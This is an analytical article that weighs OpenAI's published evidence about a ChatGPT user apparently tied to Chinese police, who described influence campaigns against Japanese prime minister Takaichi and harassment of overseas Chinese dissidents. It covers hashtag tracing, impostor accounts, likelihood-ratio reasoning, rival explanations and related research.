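OpenAI names one hashtag from the set, a Japanese phrase that it translates as "right-wing symbiont". A symbiont is an organism that lives closely with another, so the phrase presumably meant that Takaichi and the far right depended on each other. Axios reported that researchers had traced the whole set to public posts, but OpenAI's report describes tracing only this hashtag and a later variant.

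Investigators found the hashtag in small quantities on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, Google's blogging service, from late October 2025. This is much better evidence than posts that merely shared the campaign's themes, because many people in Japan think Takaichi is too far to the right and would say so online whether or not the Chinese police had a campaign. "Right-wing symbiont" is an unusual name for a politician, and the user had written it in a document that was not meant for the public.

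A distinctive hashtag can be much stronger evidence than a common criticism, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a real campaign would leave a findable trace of its hashtag nine times in ten, and strangers would happen to use the same phrase in the same few weeks once in a thousand. Finding the hashtag would then multiply the odds that the campaign was real by 900, while finding posts that call Takaichi far-right would barely change the odds. This calculation ignores the possibility that the user came across the posts and took credit for them, though hardly anyone seems to have seen the posts.

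The posts also matched the rest of the plan. A Blogspot account registered in October 2025 used the hashtag on a meme claiming that Takaichi had secretly met the head of Issuikai, a Japanese nationalist group. The meme used a photograph of him with Takaichi pasted in. The same account posted a meme about American beef taking over half of Japan's market after a "50% tariff shock". Its title was in Chinese, although the caption was in Japanese and the post was addressed to Japanese readers.

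The investigators also checked dates. The YouTube channel opened on 27 October, all of the Pixiv account's posts went up that day, and other accounts were created around then. YouTube records when a channel opens, so its owner can't simply make up the date. But a cluster of new accounts in late October would be weak evidence without the hashtag, because Takaichi took office that month and a new prime minister attracts new critics.

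In November the investigators found accounts using a version of the hashtag with one character added. The new version meant the same thing but was more idiomatic Japanese, which suggests that whoever wrote the original was not a native speaker. The accounts shared the same memes as the October posts, which is evidence of a link but not proof, since anyone can copy a public image.

The YouTube channel provided a better connection. It carried the same video of Takaichi three times:

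- on 27 October, under the English title "Right-wing Symbiotes"
- on 6 November, with the original hashtag
- on 18 November, with the reworded hashtag

The simplest explanation for the corrected Japanese is that the operators noticed their mistake, or were told about it, and started using the better phrase. A stranger who had copied the memes might also have corrected the Japanese, but could not have posted the video on somebody else's channel. Not all of the operators switched at once. On 19 November, an X account that had insulted the dissident Teacher Li in January posted five tweets with the original wording.

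This connection let OpenAI identify posts from the campaign that the status report did not cover. Some of the November accounts also criticized, in English, Takaichi's remark about military help for Taiwan. The user could not have described those posts in October because Takaichi had not yet made the remark. The investigators could link them to the campaign only because the same accounts were also spreading the memes.

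OpenAI also noted that Spamouflage had used Blogspot and Pixiv before, as Meta reported in 2023. So many people use Blogspot that this overlap is little evidence of a link. Pixiv is a less common place for political propaganda, but its use is still weaker evidence than the hashtag, because other operators could use it too.

### How many people saw it?

Almost nobody saw the posts the investigators found. On 28 November, the most popular version of the YouTube video had four views, some of which could have come from the operators or the investigators. The most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views. Tweets and Pixiv posts typically had no likes, replies or shares. OpenAI thinks many of the posts had so few views that they probably never reached a genuine reader.

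The investigators probably saw only what was left of a larger campaign. By the user's count, platforms took down almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days. OpenAI does not name the platforms or report that any of them confirmed the number. The claim is believable because a writer who wanted to impress a superior had little reason to invent a failure, though it could also have served as an excuse for poor results. If it is true, posts on the removed accounts may have reached more people than the posts that survived, but they were online for only a few days.

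A search of public posts also can't show what the operators did in private. The Washington Examiner's *China's all-out campaign against Japan includes AI warfare, blacklists, and WWII grievances* (2026) said that the Chinese authorities had reportedly flooded political offices with emails from invented foreign residents. OpenAI mentions those emails only as a suggestion in the plan and does not report that anyone sent one. Japanese politicians' staff could check their inboxes for them, but no politician appears to have publicly reported receiving any.

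### Other research on campaigns against Takaichi

Several groups of researchers, using no evidence from ChatGPT, have found what they believe to be Chinese campaigns against Takaichi. Most of their work concerns the election of 8 February 2026, more than two months after OpenAI's last recorded checks. It therefore can't confirm the user's status report, but it makes it more plausible that Chinese operators would have attacked her in October.

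The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research institute in Washington, published the most detailed account in English. In FDD's *Chinese Online Influence Operation Spreads Anti-American Conspiracy Claims* (2026), Maria Riofrio and Max Lesser describe a network of more than 330 fake accounts active between December 2025 and February 2026. Each of the network's six clusters had its own subject, and one portrayed Takaichi as corrupt and militaristic. Reuters reported that this cluster consisted of 35 X accounts and nine Tumblr channels, and that some posts called her a "cult-backed" leader who was driving Japan towards war.

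FDD considers the network very likely Chinese. The posts followed Beijing's official positions, and the methods resembled Spamouflage's. The accounts were busiest during Chinese business hours, and X's location feature showed that several were based in Hong Kong or connected through the Chinese version of its Android app. The location data is the strongest evidence here. The accounts posed as Japanese, and their active hours do little to disprove that, because Tokyo is only one hour ahead of Beijing. FDD had no internal document to compare with the posts, so it inferred the operators' identity from their behaviour.

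Likes can be a poor guide to reach. One tweet accusing Takaichi of belonging to a cult got two likes but more than 1,000 views, according to Reuters. In another cluster, six accounts with fewer than ten followers each drew nearly 18,000 views for posts about Donald Trump and fentanyl. Other fake accounts had replied to and reposted such messages in bulk, which can lead a platform's algorithm to show them to real users. The October campaign against Takaichi seems not to have been amplified this way, or to have lost that amplification when the platforms removed the accounts.

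Japanese newspapers reported larger networks. Nikkei identified about 400 accounts it considered Chinese, according to Asia Business Daily's *Over 400 China-Linked Accounts Conducted Online Operations Criticizing Takaichi During Japan's Election*. The accounts spread hashtags such as "Takaichi Sanae, traitor to the people" and often mentioned the Unification Church, whose ties to the ruling Liberal Democratic Party have been controversial since the assassination of former prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022. At least 76% of the accounts were created in December or later, and X had restricted or frozen more than 40% of them by 4 February. Asia Business Daily says the accounts were anonymous and coordinated their posts, but that would fit a covert campaign from any country, so the attribution to China must depend on other evidence.

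Asia Business Daily's *3,000 Critical Accounts Active Ahead of Japan's General Election* reported that the Yomiuri newspaper, citing the analysis firm Japan Nexus Intelligence, put the number of accounts at around 3,000. All of them appeared between 19 and 24 January, as Takaichi was calling the election. The three totals should not be added together, because they may include some of the same accounts. Nikkei judged that the accounts it found had a limited effect on the election, in which the LDP won more than two-thirds of the seats.

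Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company, studied part of the same period as OpenAI, using its models to look for patterns in more than 1.1 million social media posts. Yomiuri then checked one of the hypotheses with officials and experts. Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Media* describes the finding as a "silent six days" after Takaichi's Taiwan remark, when China apparently watched the reaction in Japan before the criticism began. A Japanese official told Yomiuri that this seemed plausible, although decision-making in China was "like a black box". Even with such a pause, the criticism started faster than the October campaign, which took about two weeks to go from a draft plan to public posts.

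China can attack Takaichi openly. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Normalising disinformation*, which also draws on work by Japan Nexus Intelligence, found that Beijing was relying more on state media and diplomats' accounts to damage Japan's reputation, partly because open messaging carries less risk than a covert network. After the Taiwan remark, a Chinese diplomat in Japan threatened to "cut off" Takaichi's "filthy head", according to the Washington Examiner. That threat made international news, while the memes about symbionts seem to have gone unnoticed until OpenAI published them.

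### Japan's response

The Japanese government took the reports seriously even though the campaign's audiences were small. On 27 February, two days after OpenAI published the case, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara said at a briefing that the situation "threatens the very foundations of democracy", the Washington Examiner reported. A spokesperson for Takaichi told Reuters that her office knew of suspicious foreign accounts posting about Japan's elections, considered them a national security threat and wanted urgent countermeasures. The Chinese embassy in Washington called FDD's analysis "groundless" and said China opposes the use of fake accounts.

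On the day of Kihara's briefing, the LDP approved plans for a stronger intelligence bureau and a compulsory register of people working for foreign governments. The register could expose a Japanese influencer who took money from a foreign state, if the influencer registered or the authorities found out. It would do little about an anonymous account run from a Chinese province. The plans also responded to broader Chinese threats, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI's report contributed to them.

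Japan's armed forces have since tried to answer Chinese claims directly. The Defence Ministry's spokesman opened an X account on 26 June, and the country's top uniformed officer, General Hiroaki Uchikura, opened one a week later. Jiji Press' *Japan Officials Open X Accounts amid China's Cognitive Warfare* reported in July that each account had more than 30,000 followers.

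## How did investigators check the claims about harassed dissidents?

OpenAI's investigators had less information about the operations against dissidents than about the one against Takaichi. Some of the dissident operations were more than two years old, and OpenAI mentions no advance plan for any of them. The investigators searched online for the most distinctive details in each of the user's descriptions, such as an odd name or a combination of names.

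In six cases, OpenAI found material that closely resembled what the user had claimed. As with the Takaichi posts, strangers may have made the material, or the user may have taken credit for other people's work. Some of the matches rule out these possibilities much better than others.

### The "pro-Japan exhibition hall"

The user called the website that exposed more than 20 dissidents' personal information a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". The name makes sense as an insult, since Chinese nationalists often compare people they consider disloyal to those who collaborated with Japan in the Second World War.

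The investigators found the same Chinese phrase, in calligraphy, as the logo of a website called revealscum[.]com. OpenAI's *Operation "Spamouflage"* (2024) had first exposed the site, reporting that people working for Spamouflage asked ChatGPT in 2023 to debug code for the site's visual theme. The site published criticism and personal details of Chinese people abroad who had spoken out against their government, and one page was titled "traitor". ChatGPT had not written any of this content.

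OpenAI had two sets of ChatGPT records that led to the same website. In one, Spamouflage operators were fixing the site's code, and in the other, someone associated with Chinese law enforcement described the site as the work of "cyber special operations" teams. This link is stronger evidence than a match between a private text and a public page, and it supports Meta's 2023 attribution of Spamouflage.

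The logo alone would not prove inside knowledge, because anyone could have seen it on the site, and OpenAI had published the site's address in May 2024. A user who wanted to pad a status report could have found the project there and claimed credit for it, although a superior in the same organisation might well have known who really built it. OpenAI does not report counting the people on the site, so the figure of more than 20 comes only from the user. There is also no public evidence of how the exposure affected those people.

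### The false death of Jie Lijian

According to the user, operators tried to harass Jie Lijian, a human-rights activist in Southern California, by announcing that he had died. They made a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone, then posted them online in large numbers.

In October 2023, the Chinese service of Voice of America, a broadcaster funded by the US government, reported that false claims of Jie's death had spread on the Chinese internet that August. The passage OpenAI quotes describes "mass-produced and widely reposted" messages with fake obituaries, memorial photographs, mourning halls and gravestones.

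The article is good evidence that the hoax took place, because journalists documented it without OpenAI's help and long before the company published the case. It is weaker evidence that the police were responsible, because anyone could have read the article and then claimed the hoax, and OpenAI does not give the date of the user's prompt.

The investigators then found an X account whose name translates as "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee". The account dates from July 2023, but its first tweet, an obituary for Jie, appeared only on 24 August. The delay suggests that somebody prepared the account in advance rather than in response to news of a death. However, X lets people rename their accounts, so the owner may have opened this one for another purpose. It last posted in April 2024. OpenAI says it cannot attribute the account directly to any specific operation.

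Lyngaas gave the hoax as his first example of investigators matching the user's descriptions with real online "activity and impact". They found activity, but neither he nor OpenAI offers evidence of impact, such as how many people believed the obituary or whether it frightened Jie's family.

### Hui Bo's restricted account and its copies

The user said that operators had provoked Hui Bo, a Chinese dissident with about 11,000 followers on X, into arguments and then reported him thousands of times. The user claimed that X had restricted Hui Bo's account as a result.

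When the investigators checked Hui's profile on 29 November 2025, they did find a restriction. Visitors had to click through a warning page to see the profile, but the account still had its blue tick and its followers.

The user was right about the restriction, but that does not show what caused it. X may have acted on false complaints or on complaints from ordinary users, or its software may have applied the restriction automatically. Hui may also have broken a rule in one of the arguments. OpenAI could not confirm whether anyone had sent the false complaints, and it does not say when the restriction began. X's records could probably show what caused the restriction.

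Account owners may also not know whether or why they have been restricted. In November 2024 the owner of the Teacher Li account, which had 1.8 million followers, posted that they believed X had "shadow-banned" it, which means limiting how widely an account's posts appear without telling the owner. The owner speculated that the restriction was related to the second anniversary of the White Paper protests, which spread across Chinese cities in November 2022. ARTICLE 19's *China*, an appeal by the free-expression group, called on X to lift the ban and explain its actions in detail. False complaints could cause such a restriction, but so could a fault in X's software.

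The user's other claim about Hui, that operators had created dozens of copies of his account, is better supported. When the investigators searched X for his name, the top results were impostor accounts with his name and profile picture. The user had said the copies were meant to produce this result. OpenAI published a picture of some of these accounts but no total, so "dozens" comes only from the user.

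Fraudsters also copy accounts, but so many of them seem unlikely to have picked someone with 11,000 followers at once. Some of the copies also displayed an email address and a phone number that were not on the real profile, which OpenAI thinks may have been a further attempt to harass Hui. OpenAI does not say whose contact details they were. If they were Hui's, the copies were exposing his private information, and if they were the operators', people trying to reach him could have ended up writing to the police.

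### Impersonators on Bluesky

The user said that teams had also created Bluesky accounts in the names of leading dissidents, aiming to do so before the dissidents joined the platform themselves. The investigators searched Bluesky by hand and found five accounts that appeared to impersonate Hui. A free online tool that looks up when people joined Bluesky showed that all five accounts had joined on 5 December 2024.

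Investigators found smaller batches of accounts imitating Teacher Li and Cai Xia, a former professor at the Central Party School, where the Communist Party trains its officials. In April 2024, OpenAI had already found an X account that posted criticism of Cai in English, using text that Spamouflage had generated with ChatGPT. All ten comments on the post came from other accounts that used the network's text.

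Five copies of Hui's profile on one day almost certainly came from a single person or group. The date doesn't show who that was, because OpenAI doesn't say the user mentioned a date. The choice of names is better evidence. An impersonator looking for money would probably have started with someone better known than Hui, and the user had described a campaign against Hui on X that used the same tactic.

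Only the user's text explains what the accounts were for. A Bluesky moderator who saw five accounts named Hui Bo would probably have taken them for spam. The accounts may have confused people looking for the dissidents, but OpenAI does not report that they deterred any of the dissidents from joining Bluesky.

### Wang Dan and two others

Wang Dan, the former Tiananmen student leader, had previously been accused of sexual abuse. According to the user, operators then made up a series of claims linking him and two other dissidents to the scandal. OpenAI mentions the original accusation without judging it and does not suggest that the operators invented it.

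The investigators searched for the three names together and found posts on blogs, Reddit, YouTube, Tumblr, Behance (a site where designers show their work) and other platforms. The posts seem to have started around mid-2023 and used sensational language, much of it homophobic and pornographic.

OpenAI points out that this material always named the same three people. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because a search for three names together is bound to favour pages that contain all three. A better test, which OpenAI does not describe, would be to search for posts about Wang and the scandal and count how many also named the other two. If most did, the combination would be nearly as distinctive as the Takaichi hashtag.

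The range of platforms is more telling. Someone with a genuine grievance against three political activists might write about it on Reddit, but would be unlikely to post it on a site for designers' portfolios. Spamouflage tended to post the same material on almost any site that would accept it. However, OpenAI does not say how many posts there were or tie the accounts to a particular operation. It also withholds the names of the other two dissidents, which spares them more publicity for the smear but prevents outsiders from repeating the search.

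### The account that linked two campaigns

Li Ying, known online as Teacher Li, is an artist based in Milan. His X account has become a clearing house for news from inside China, according to China Heritage's *Xi Jinping's Empire of Tedium*. In May 2024, Safeguard Defenders, a human-rights group founded in 2016 and based in Spain, published an investigation into Beijing's attempts to silence him.

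The user described attacks on Li and the group. OpenAI notes that earlier public reports had already tied Chinese public-security forces to campaigns against both, so anyone who followed the subject could have made this claim. The claim was more interesting because a single X account had attacked both Li and the group and later attacked Takaichi.

Between 13 and 17 January 2025, this account replied nine times to a tweet in which Li quoted a study by Safeguard Defenders. The replies insulted Li and the group and accused them of being foreign spies. One included a meme that labelled a figure as a spy and named it after Dinah Gardner, the group's research director. Another meme combined a press photograph of the group's founder, Peter Dahlin, with an image of the killing of George Floyd and a sarcastic caption about human rights in America.

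The account then posted nothing for ten months. On 19 November it posted five tweets with the original version of the hashtag against Takaichi, and a sixth in the same style without the hashtag. One of the tweets called her "one of the most dangerous women in the world" and accused her of threatening war with China over Taiwan. OpenAI found no other activity on the account before that day.

The same account took part in the campaigns against Li, Safeguard Defenders and Takaichi, which the user had described as the work of one organisation. It is hard to see an ordinary critic doing this. A Japanese voter who disliked Takaichi would have had little reason to spend five days in January insulting a Chinese artist in Milan. A Chinese nationalist might have disliked all three targets, but would also have had to leave the account silent for most of the year and then come across a hashtag that hardly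 anyone was using.

But this is only one account, and its owner could have been a contractor who ran accounts for several clients. In that case, the tweets would link two jobs without showing that both came from the same office. Nothing in the account leads directly to the ChatGPT user, either.

OpenAI seems to have misdated Dahlin's arrest. It writes that when the January replies were posted, Chinese police had arrested him in Beijing "a few days earlier", but the Guardian article it links to is from January 2016, nine years before the replies. The connection between the two sets of tweets is unaffected, but a nine-year-old arrest doesn't explain why the account targeted Dahlin when it did.

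Researchers at Graphika found a different campaign involving Safeguard Defenders in the same month. Guilbert (2025) reported for Euronews that after floods killed at least 225 people in and around Valencia in October 2024, Spamouflage accounts on Facebook, TikTok and X posed as the group and urged people to overthrow the Spanish government. Graphika said it had never before seen Spamouflage directly call for the overthrow of a foreign government. It thought the operators almost certainly wanted to discredit human-rights groups and disrupt political debate in Western countries.

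Graphika published this more than a year before OpenAI's report, so it could not have relied on the user's claims. Graphika's work makes the claim about Safeguard Defenders more believable, though it doesn't show that the same people ran the account that insulted Li.

The attacks continued after OpenAI's report. Graphika's *Save the Date for Spamouflage* describes fake accounts on Facebook and X that spread altered flyers and false information about a Safeguard Defenders event in June and July 2026. Graphika had not seen the network use altered flyers before. Li also remained a target. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that other users had asked ChatGPT for insults to post at his team's account.

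### What the targets have said

Li's team appears to have answered OpenAI's report publicly in *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The statement says the report confirms that the Communist Party uses AI for cyberattacks and online harassment, which dissidents abroad have experienced for years. It adds that the people responsible are not an "ordinary hacker group or spontaneous online mob".

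The evidence supports the second point better than the first. Five impersonator accounts joined Bluesky on the same day, which is hard to explain as the work of a spontaneous mob. The statement goes further than OpenAI does on AI, presenting DeepSeek and Qwen as tools that helped write content and monitor targets rather than as experiments. It also treats the user's figure of 300 operators as established.

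The targets' statements from before February 2026 are useful in a different way, because OpenAI's report cannot have influenced them. Li had complained about X's treatment of the account more than a year earlier. Chinascope's *Rights Activist in California Received Threats to His Life* reports that Jie spoke of being followed in the run-up to the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics. At a demonstration in Hollywood on 31 October, a middle-aged man kept taking pictures of the protesters, and Jie said he suspected the man was stalking them. Three days later, someone in a car watched participants at a protest outside the Chinese consulate in Los Angeles. On 8 November, a car hit Jie while he was cycling, leaving him with bruises and a broken phone.

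Chinascope's headline suggests the Communist Party may have been involved. The incidents in the article could also have innocent explanations, since people often film street performances in Hollywood and drivers sometimes hit cyclists by accident. They show that Jie felt under threat well before the fake obituary, but they are weak evidence of who made it.

OpenAI does not mention asking any of the dissidents about the user's claims, and Lyngaas's story doesn't quote any of them. The dissidents may be able to fill some gaps. For example, Hui could say whether X ever told him why it had restricted his account, and whether the phone number on the copies was his.

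## How far does the evidence support the account?

A match between the user's text and a public post can show that someone ran a campaign and that the user knew about it, but not who employed the operators or how many there were. News stories usually did not distinguish between these claims. OpenAI does not grade them separately, but its published evidence supports them roughly as follows.

| Claim | Support | Main reason |
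|---|---|---|
| The operations happened | Strong for several online operations, untested for the offline ones | Posts, accounts and a website fit the user's descriptions |
| The user had inside knowledge of them | Strong for the Takaichi campaign, moderate for the older operations | The user outlined the Takaichi campaign before its first known posts |
| Chinese law enforcement ran them | Moderate | OpenAI and Meta both assert a link to the police but publish little of their evidence for it |
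| The figures for staff and success are true | Weak | They come only from the user |

### What a match can show

A likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if a rival is true. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose the user was either an insider who knew the operations from work or an outsider who filled the reports with material found online. A sceptical reader might initially think the outsider four times as likely. The numbers here are illustrative.

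| Evidence | Probability if insider | Probability if outsider | Likelihood ratio | New odds of inside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user names a hashtag that investigators then find on a few obscure posts | 60% | 1% | 60 | 15 to 1, or 94% |
| The user describes a fake obituary that the press has already reported | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 3 to 8, or 27% |

In both cases, investigators read a claim and then found something online that matched it. An outsider could have learned about Jie Lijian's fake obituary from Voice of America's 2023 article. But OpenAI found only a handful of posts with the campaign's hashtags, so an outsider would have had to happen to see one within days.

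The plan is even better evidence of inside knowledge. The user showed it to ChatGPT in mid-October, and the earliest posts that OpenAI dates are from 27 October, so the user couldn't have copied the plan from them. The plan also combined accusations of far-right leanings with anger about American tariffs, and the same small group of accounts later posted about both.

None of this evidence helps confirm the staffing figures. If the user's province had 30 operators rather than 300, they could still have produced the few posts that OpenAI found. The posts are about equally likely under either number, so they barely change the odds between the two.

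Adding more matches gives limited extra support because the matches are not fully independent. If they were, six with a ratio of 1.5 each would give a combined ratio of about 11. But an outsider could have learned several of the older stories in an afternoon of reading about harassed dissidents. Hui Bo's impostors on X and on Bluesky are also closer to one piece of evidence than two, since anyone who knew about the first batch might have looked for the second.

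### Rival explanations

The user may have exaggerated to impress a superior. This would affect the reported results more than the staffing figures, because a superior probably has some idea of how many people work in the province. Even so, the 300 operators could include officers who spent only an hour a week on the work.

It is hard to judge whether the figure of 50,000 posts is even plausible, because OpenAI gives neither the period in which they were made nor the size of the unit that made them. If all 300 operators shared the work equally, each would have made about 167 posts, which is roughly eight per working day over a month but fewer than one per working day over a year.

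Success is easier to exaggerate because claiming it means claiming to have caused something. A dissident might post less because of harassment, a new job or exhaustion, and an operator who wanted credit would have no reason to find out which. But even a boastful report usually describes something that happened, so exaggeration would not weaken the evidence for the Takaichi campaign.

A contractor would have had a different reason to exaggerate. OpenAI's February publication includes sales talk from the user linked to the Russian network Rybar. This user had ChatGPT translate a list of services for unnamed clients, and sketched campaigns in Africa that would cost up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the pitches.

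The Chinese user's texts, as OpenAI describes them, don't read much like a sales pitch. They recorded that platforms had taken down almost 200 accounts and that very few of the unit's posts drew much response, which a salesperson would probably have left out. But the user could still have been a contractor reporting honestly to the police, an existing client. In that case, some of the 300 operators might have been the contractor's employees.

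A hoax is harder to rule out for the Takaichi campaign than for the case as a whole. One person could have written the plan, opened the YouTube, Pixiv and Blogspot accounts, posted the memes and then described them to ChatGPT as the work of a large organisation, and all the public traces would look the same.

But the hoaxer would also have needed to control the X account that had insulted Teacher Li in January 2025, unless its owner adopted the hashtag by chance. It is hard to see what the hoaxer would have gained. The hoax would have worked only if OpenAI noticed, believed and published the conversations. Nobody appears to have come forward since to embarrass the company.

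Several people may have shared the ChatGPT account. In its earlier "Peer Review" case, OpenAI thought that multiple operators may have used one account. CyberScoop wrote that a law enforcement agency had uploaded the reports, while OpenAI attributes them to an individual. Sharing would help explain how one account held material on so many operations. It would also make the claims harder to judge, because one writer's accuracy about Takaichi would not show that a colleague's figures were reliable. But if colleagues separately described the same operation, their reports would partly corroborate each other. OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to tell whether the account was shared.

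Some of the investigators' matches may also be coincidences, because the user mentioned more than 100 tactics they could have searched for. If they searched for 100 claims, and each had a 5% chance of matching something by accident, they should expect about five false matches. OpenAI doesn't report how many searches failed. It also names only one hashtag from the original set, so readers can't tell whether investigators found the others.

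This is a good reason to be careful with loose matches, such as posts that smear a known dissident, but it matters much less for matches that are unlikely to occur by chance. If each of 100 claims had a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching by accident, the chance of at least one accidental match would be only about 10%.

### Did Chinese law enforcement run the operations?

Attributions made in 2023 make the user's story more plausible. Meta had linked Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement, and the FBI had attributed some of the network's social media activity to a unit of the Ministry of Public Security, as OpenAI noted in 2024. Without these attributions, a reader might reasonably doubt that a police force would spend its time making fake accounts and insulting people on X.

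The American allegations also resemble some of the user's more surprising claims. According to OpenAI, prosecutors alleged that Chinese officers hacked into livestreams, tried to recruit sympathetic influencers, published a dissident's personal information and recruited a security engineer from at least one Western communications company. The user described hacking livestreams, asking Japanese influencers for support, exposing dissidents' details and possibly infiltrating Western platforms.

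However, the allegations have been public since 2023, so anyone who wanted to fake a convincing Chinese police report could have used them as a guide. The resemblance is therefore some evidence of how the police work, but only weak evidence that this user worked for them.

The website revealscum[.]com provides a more specific connection, linking the user's reports to Spamouflage and so to the police. The weakest part of this connection for outsiders is probably Meta's attribution, which they have to take on trust.

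The details that point most clearly to the police are the hardest to check. Many Chinese organisations, including propaganda offices and private firms, could run fake accounts. Only a police force would normally arrest and interrogate a woman over a tweet or send plain-clothes officers to a critic's home town, but the user is the only source for these stories.

OpenAI may have better evidence than it has disclosed. In a case from June 2025, a user told ChatGPT that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department, and OpenAI wrote that it had no independent evidence for this. It gave no such caveat when it linked a user to Chinese law enforcement in February 2026. This suggests that OpenAI had more evidence than that user's word, unless it had become less careful with its wording.

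### What OpenAI could not verify

OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot "prove or disprove all the user's claims". Checking some of them would require evidence that only social media platforms hold, such as who filed complaints against an account. Others concern offline acts, which investigators can't check by searching the internet. As a result, the most serious claims, including the alleged impersonation of US immigration officials, remain unconfirmed.

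OpenAI cites no public warning from others about Chinese operators posing as immigration officials. It does cite such outside confirmation for another case in the same publication, "False Witness", in which scammers in Cambodia posed as American lawyers and officials. OpenAI could not verify how much money the scammers had taken, but the FBI and at least one impersonated law firm had publicly warned about the scam.

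OpenAI is not always as careful as these caveats suggest. It writes in its report that the Chinese effort "appears to be" large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained, but Axios quoted Nimmo telling reporters that the operations "are" all three. OpenAI also writes that the user's activity "paints a clear and consistent picture" of the police's approach. This consistency is weak support for the figures, because one person's reports are likely to be consistent with each other whether or not they are accurate.

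Only OpenAI has shown that it holds the conversations, and outsiders can't read them, so they can't fully check any of the matches with public evidence. For example, they can see that a hashtag appeared on Pixiv in October 2025, but they have to trust OpenAI that the hashtag was also in the status report and that the user submitted the plan two weeks earlier.

Social media companies used to share more of their raw data. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, Renée DiResta recalls that platforms often gave independent researchers data on removed accounts, and sometimes released it to the public. DiResta worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. The study that named Spamouflage also began with data that Twitter had released.

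OpenAI could have published a redacted passage from the Chinese user's reports, although private conversations are more sensitive than public tweets and the reports contain accusations against real people. Another chapter of the February report includes a translated, partly redacted excerpt from a status report that ChatGPT had produced for romance scammers in Cambodia. The excerpt lists victims, the staff assigned to them and how much the scammers hoped to take. A similar excerpt from the Chinese user's reports would have let Chinese-speaking experts judge whether the language and format were typical of police paperwork, though it would not have proved that the text was genuine.

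### China's response

China's government has rejected the story without answering it in detail. On 26 February, Mao Ning said she was "not familiar with what you mentioned" and did "not see any basis for this accusation". The fullest public version of her reply seems to be a single sentence in the Bloomberg story that The Edge Singapore carried.

The official English record omits the exchange. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 26, 2026* (2026) contains three questions, about Germany, Iran and North Korea. Adnkronos carried a Jiji Press report that Mao called the allegations completely groundless the next day, but the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 27, 2026* (2026) doesn't mention OpenAI either. The ministry evidently doesn't publish every answer in English,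 so we can't tell from these transcripts whether Mao said more.

Lyngaas asked the Chinese embassy in Washington for comment, but the story doesn't include a reply. The embassy's statements about similar research suggest what it might have said. After FDD published its analysis of fake accounts, embassy spokesperson Liu Pengyu urged those responsible to "stop making unfounded accusations and smearing others based on speculation", according to Fine Day Radio. When OpenAI exposed more Chinese campaigns in June, the embassy said it was not familiar with the research but opposed "any groundless attacks or smears against China", Telecomlive's *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent* reported.

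These denials are weak evidence either way, because the government would probably deny a covert operation whether or not it had run one. OpenAI named no officer, unit or province, which gave the ministry little to rebut. But China could have disputed the public evidence, for example by offering another explanation for the accounts that attacked both Takaichi and Teacher Li, and it has not done so.

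### OpenAI's interest in the story

OpenAI has political and commercial reasons to publish stories like this one. It says in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) that it advances its mission by building "democratic AI", which it contrasts with authoritarian governments' use of AI for surveillance and control. It also calls AI infrastructure a foundation of American technological leadership. OpenAI needs data centres to run its models, so it benefits when politicians and voters agree.

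In the June case, OpenAI was investigating people who it believed were attacking its own reputation. It reported that one group of accounts had probably spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

The February case suited the company's argument. ChatGPT refused to help a Chinese police employee attack a democratic politician, and the operation apparently went ahead with Chinese models that compete with OpenAI's. Bloomberg Law put the refusal in its headline. A company with these interests might choose cases that make it look good and describe them in the strongest terms the evidence allows.

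There is less reason to suspect that OpenAI made anything up. Its employees could have exposed a fabrication, and some of the details reflect badly on the company. For example, a user whom OpenAI associates with the Chinese police had ChatGPT polish reports about harassing dissidents. OpenAI also reported that the Takaichi posts had almost no audience, although a more successful campaign would have made a better story.

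Readers can recheck much of the public evidence, which is the best reply to doubts about OpenAI's motives. They can read the Voice of America article and the American complaint, look up when the Bluesky impostors joined, and compare the accounts with the Spamouflage data Meta released in 2023. The Voice of America article dates from 2023, so OpenAI could not have created it to suit its argument in 2026. But some posts may disappear as platforms remove accounts, and rechecking them can't confirm what the user typed into ChatGPT.

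No outside researcher appears to have published a systematic recheck of the matches. Lyngaas, Axios and CyberScoop relied mainly on OpenAI's report and what its staff told journalists, and Teacher Li's team also took its figures from the report. Repeating the figure of 300 operators does not make it more reliable. FDD and the Japanese researchers worked independently, but on other accounts.

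## Has operators' paperwork in ChatGPT exposed them before and since?

Yes, since February 2025 OpenAI has described more than ten other cases in which people involved in surveillance, propaganda or fraud used ChatGPT for office documents. Investigators often learned from these documents about clients, bosses and methods that public posts could not have shown. But it is rarely clear that the paperwork is what first exposed the operators. In a Chinese case from June 2025, OpenAI detected the accounts writing social media posts in bulk, and noticed their performance review only during the investigation.

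The table lists the main cases. The names in quotation marks are OpenAI's.

| Published | Case | Paperwork | What OpenAI found outside ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | "Peer Review", a Chinese surveillance tool | Sales pitches and a performance review | Nothing reported |
| June 2025 | "Sneer Review", Chinese propaganda | Performance review | Posts that followed the procedures in the review |
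| June 2025 | "High Five", Philippine propaganda | Pitches to clients | The five TikTok channels named in the pitches |
| October 2025 | Two proposed Chinese monitoring tools | Project plans and a proposal | Nothing reported |
| February 2026 | "Date Bait", a Cambodian romance scam | Daily reports on victims | Advertisements, but no proof of the takings |
| February 2026 | "Fish Food", the Russian network Rybar | List of services and campaign proposals | Posts, but no sign of the proposed African campaigns |
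| June 2026 | "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs", Chinese propaganda | Work reports | Posts on X |
| October 2026 | "Dark Clark", Russian propaganda | Reports to a superior | A fake research centre and forged documents |
| October 2026 | "Bogus Bylines", Iranian propaganda | Internal reports | Nearly 100 articles under false names |

### Pitches to clients

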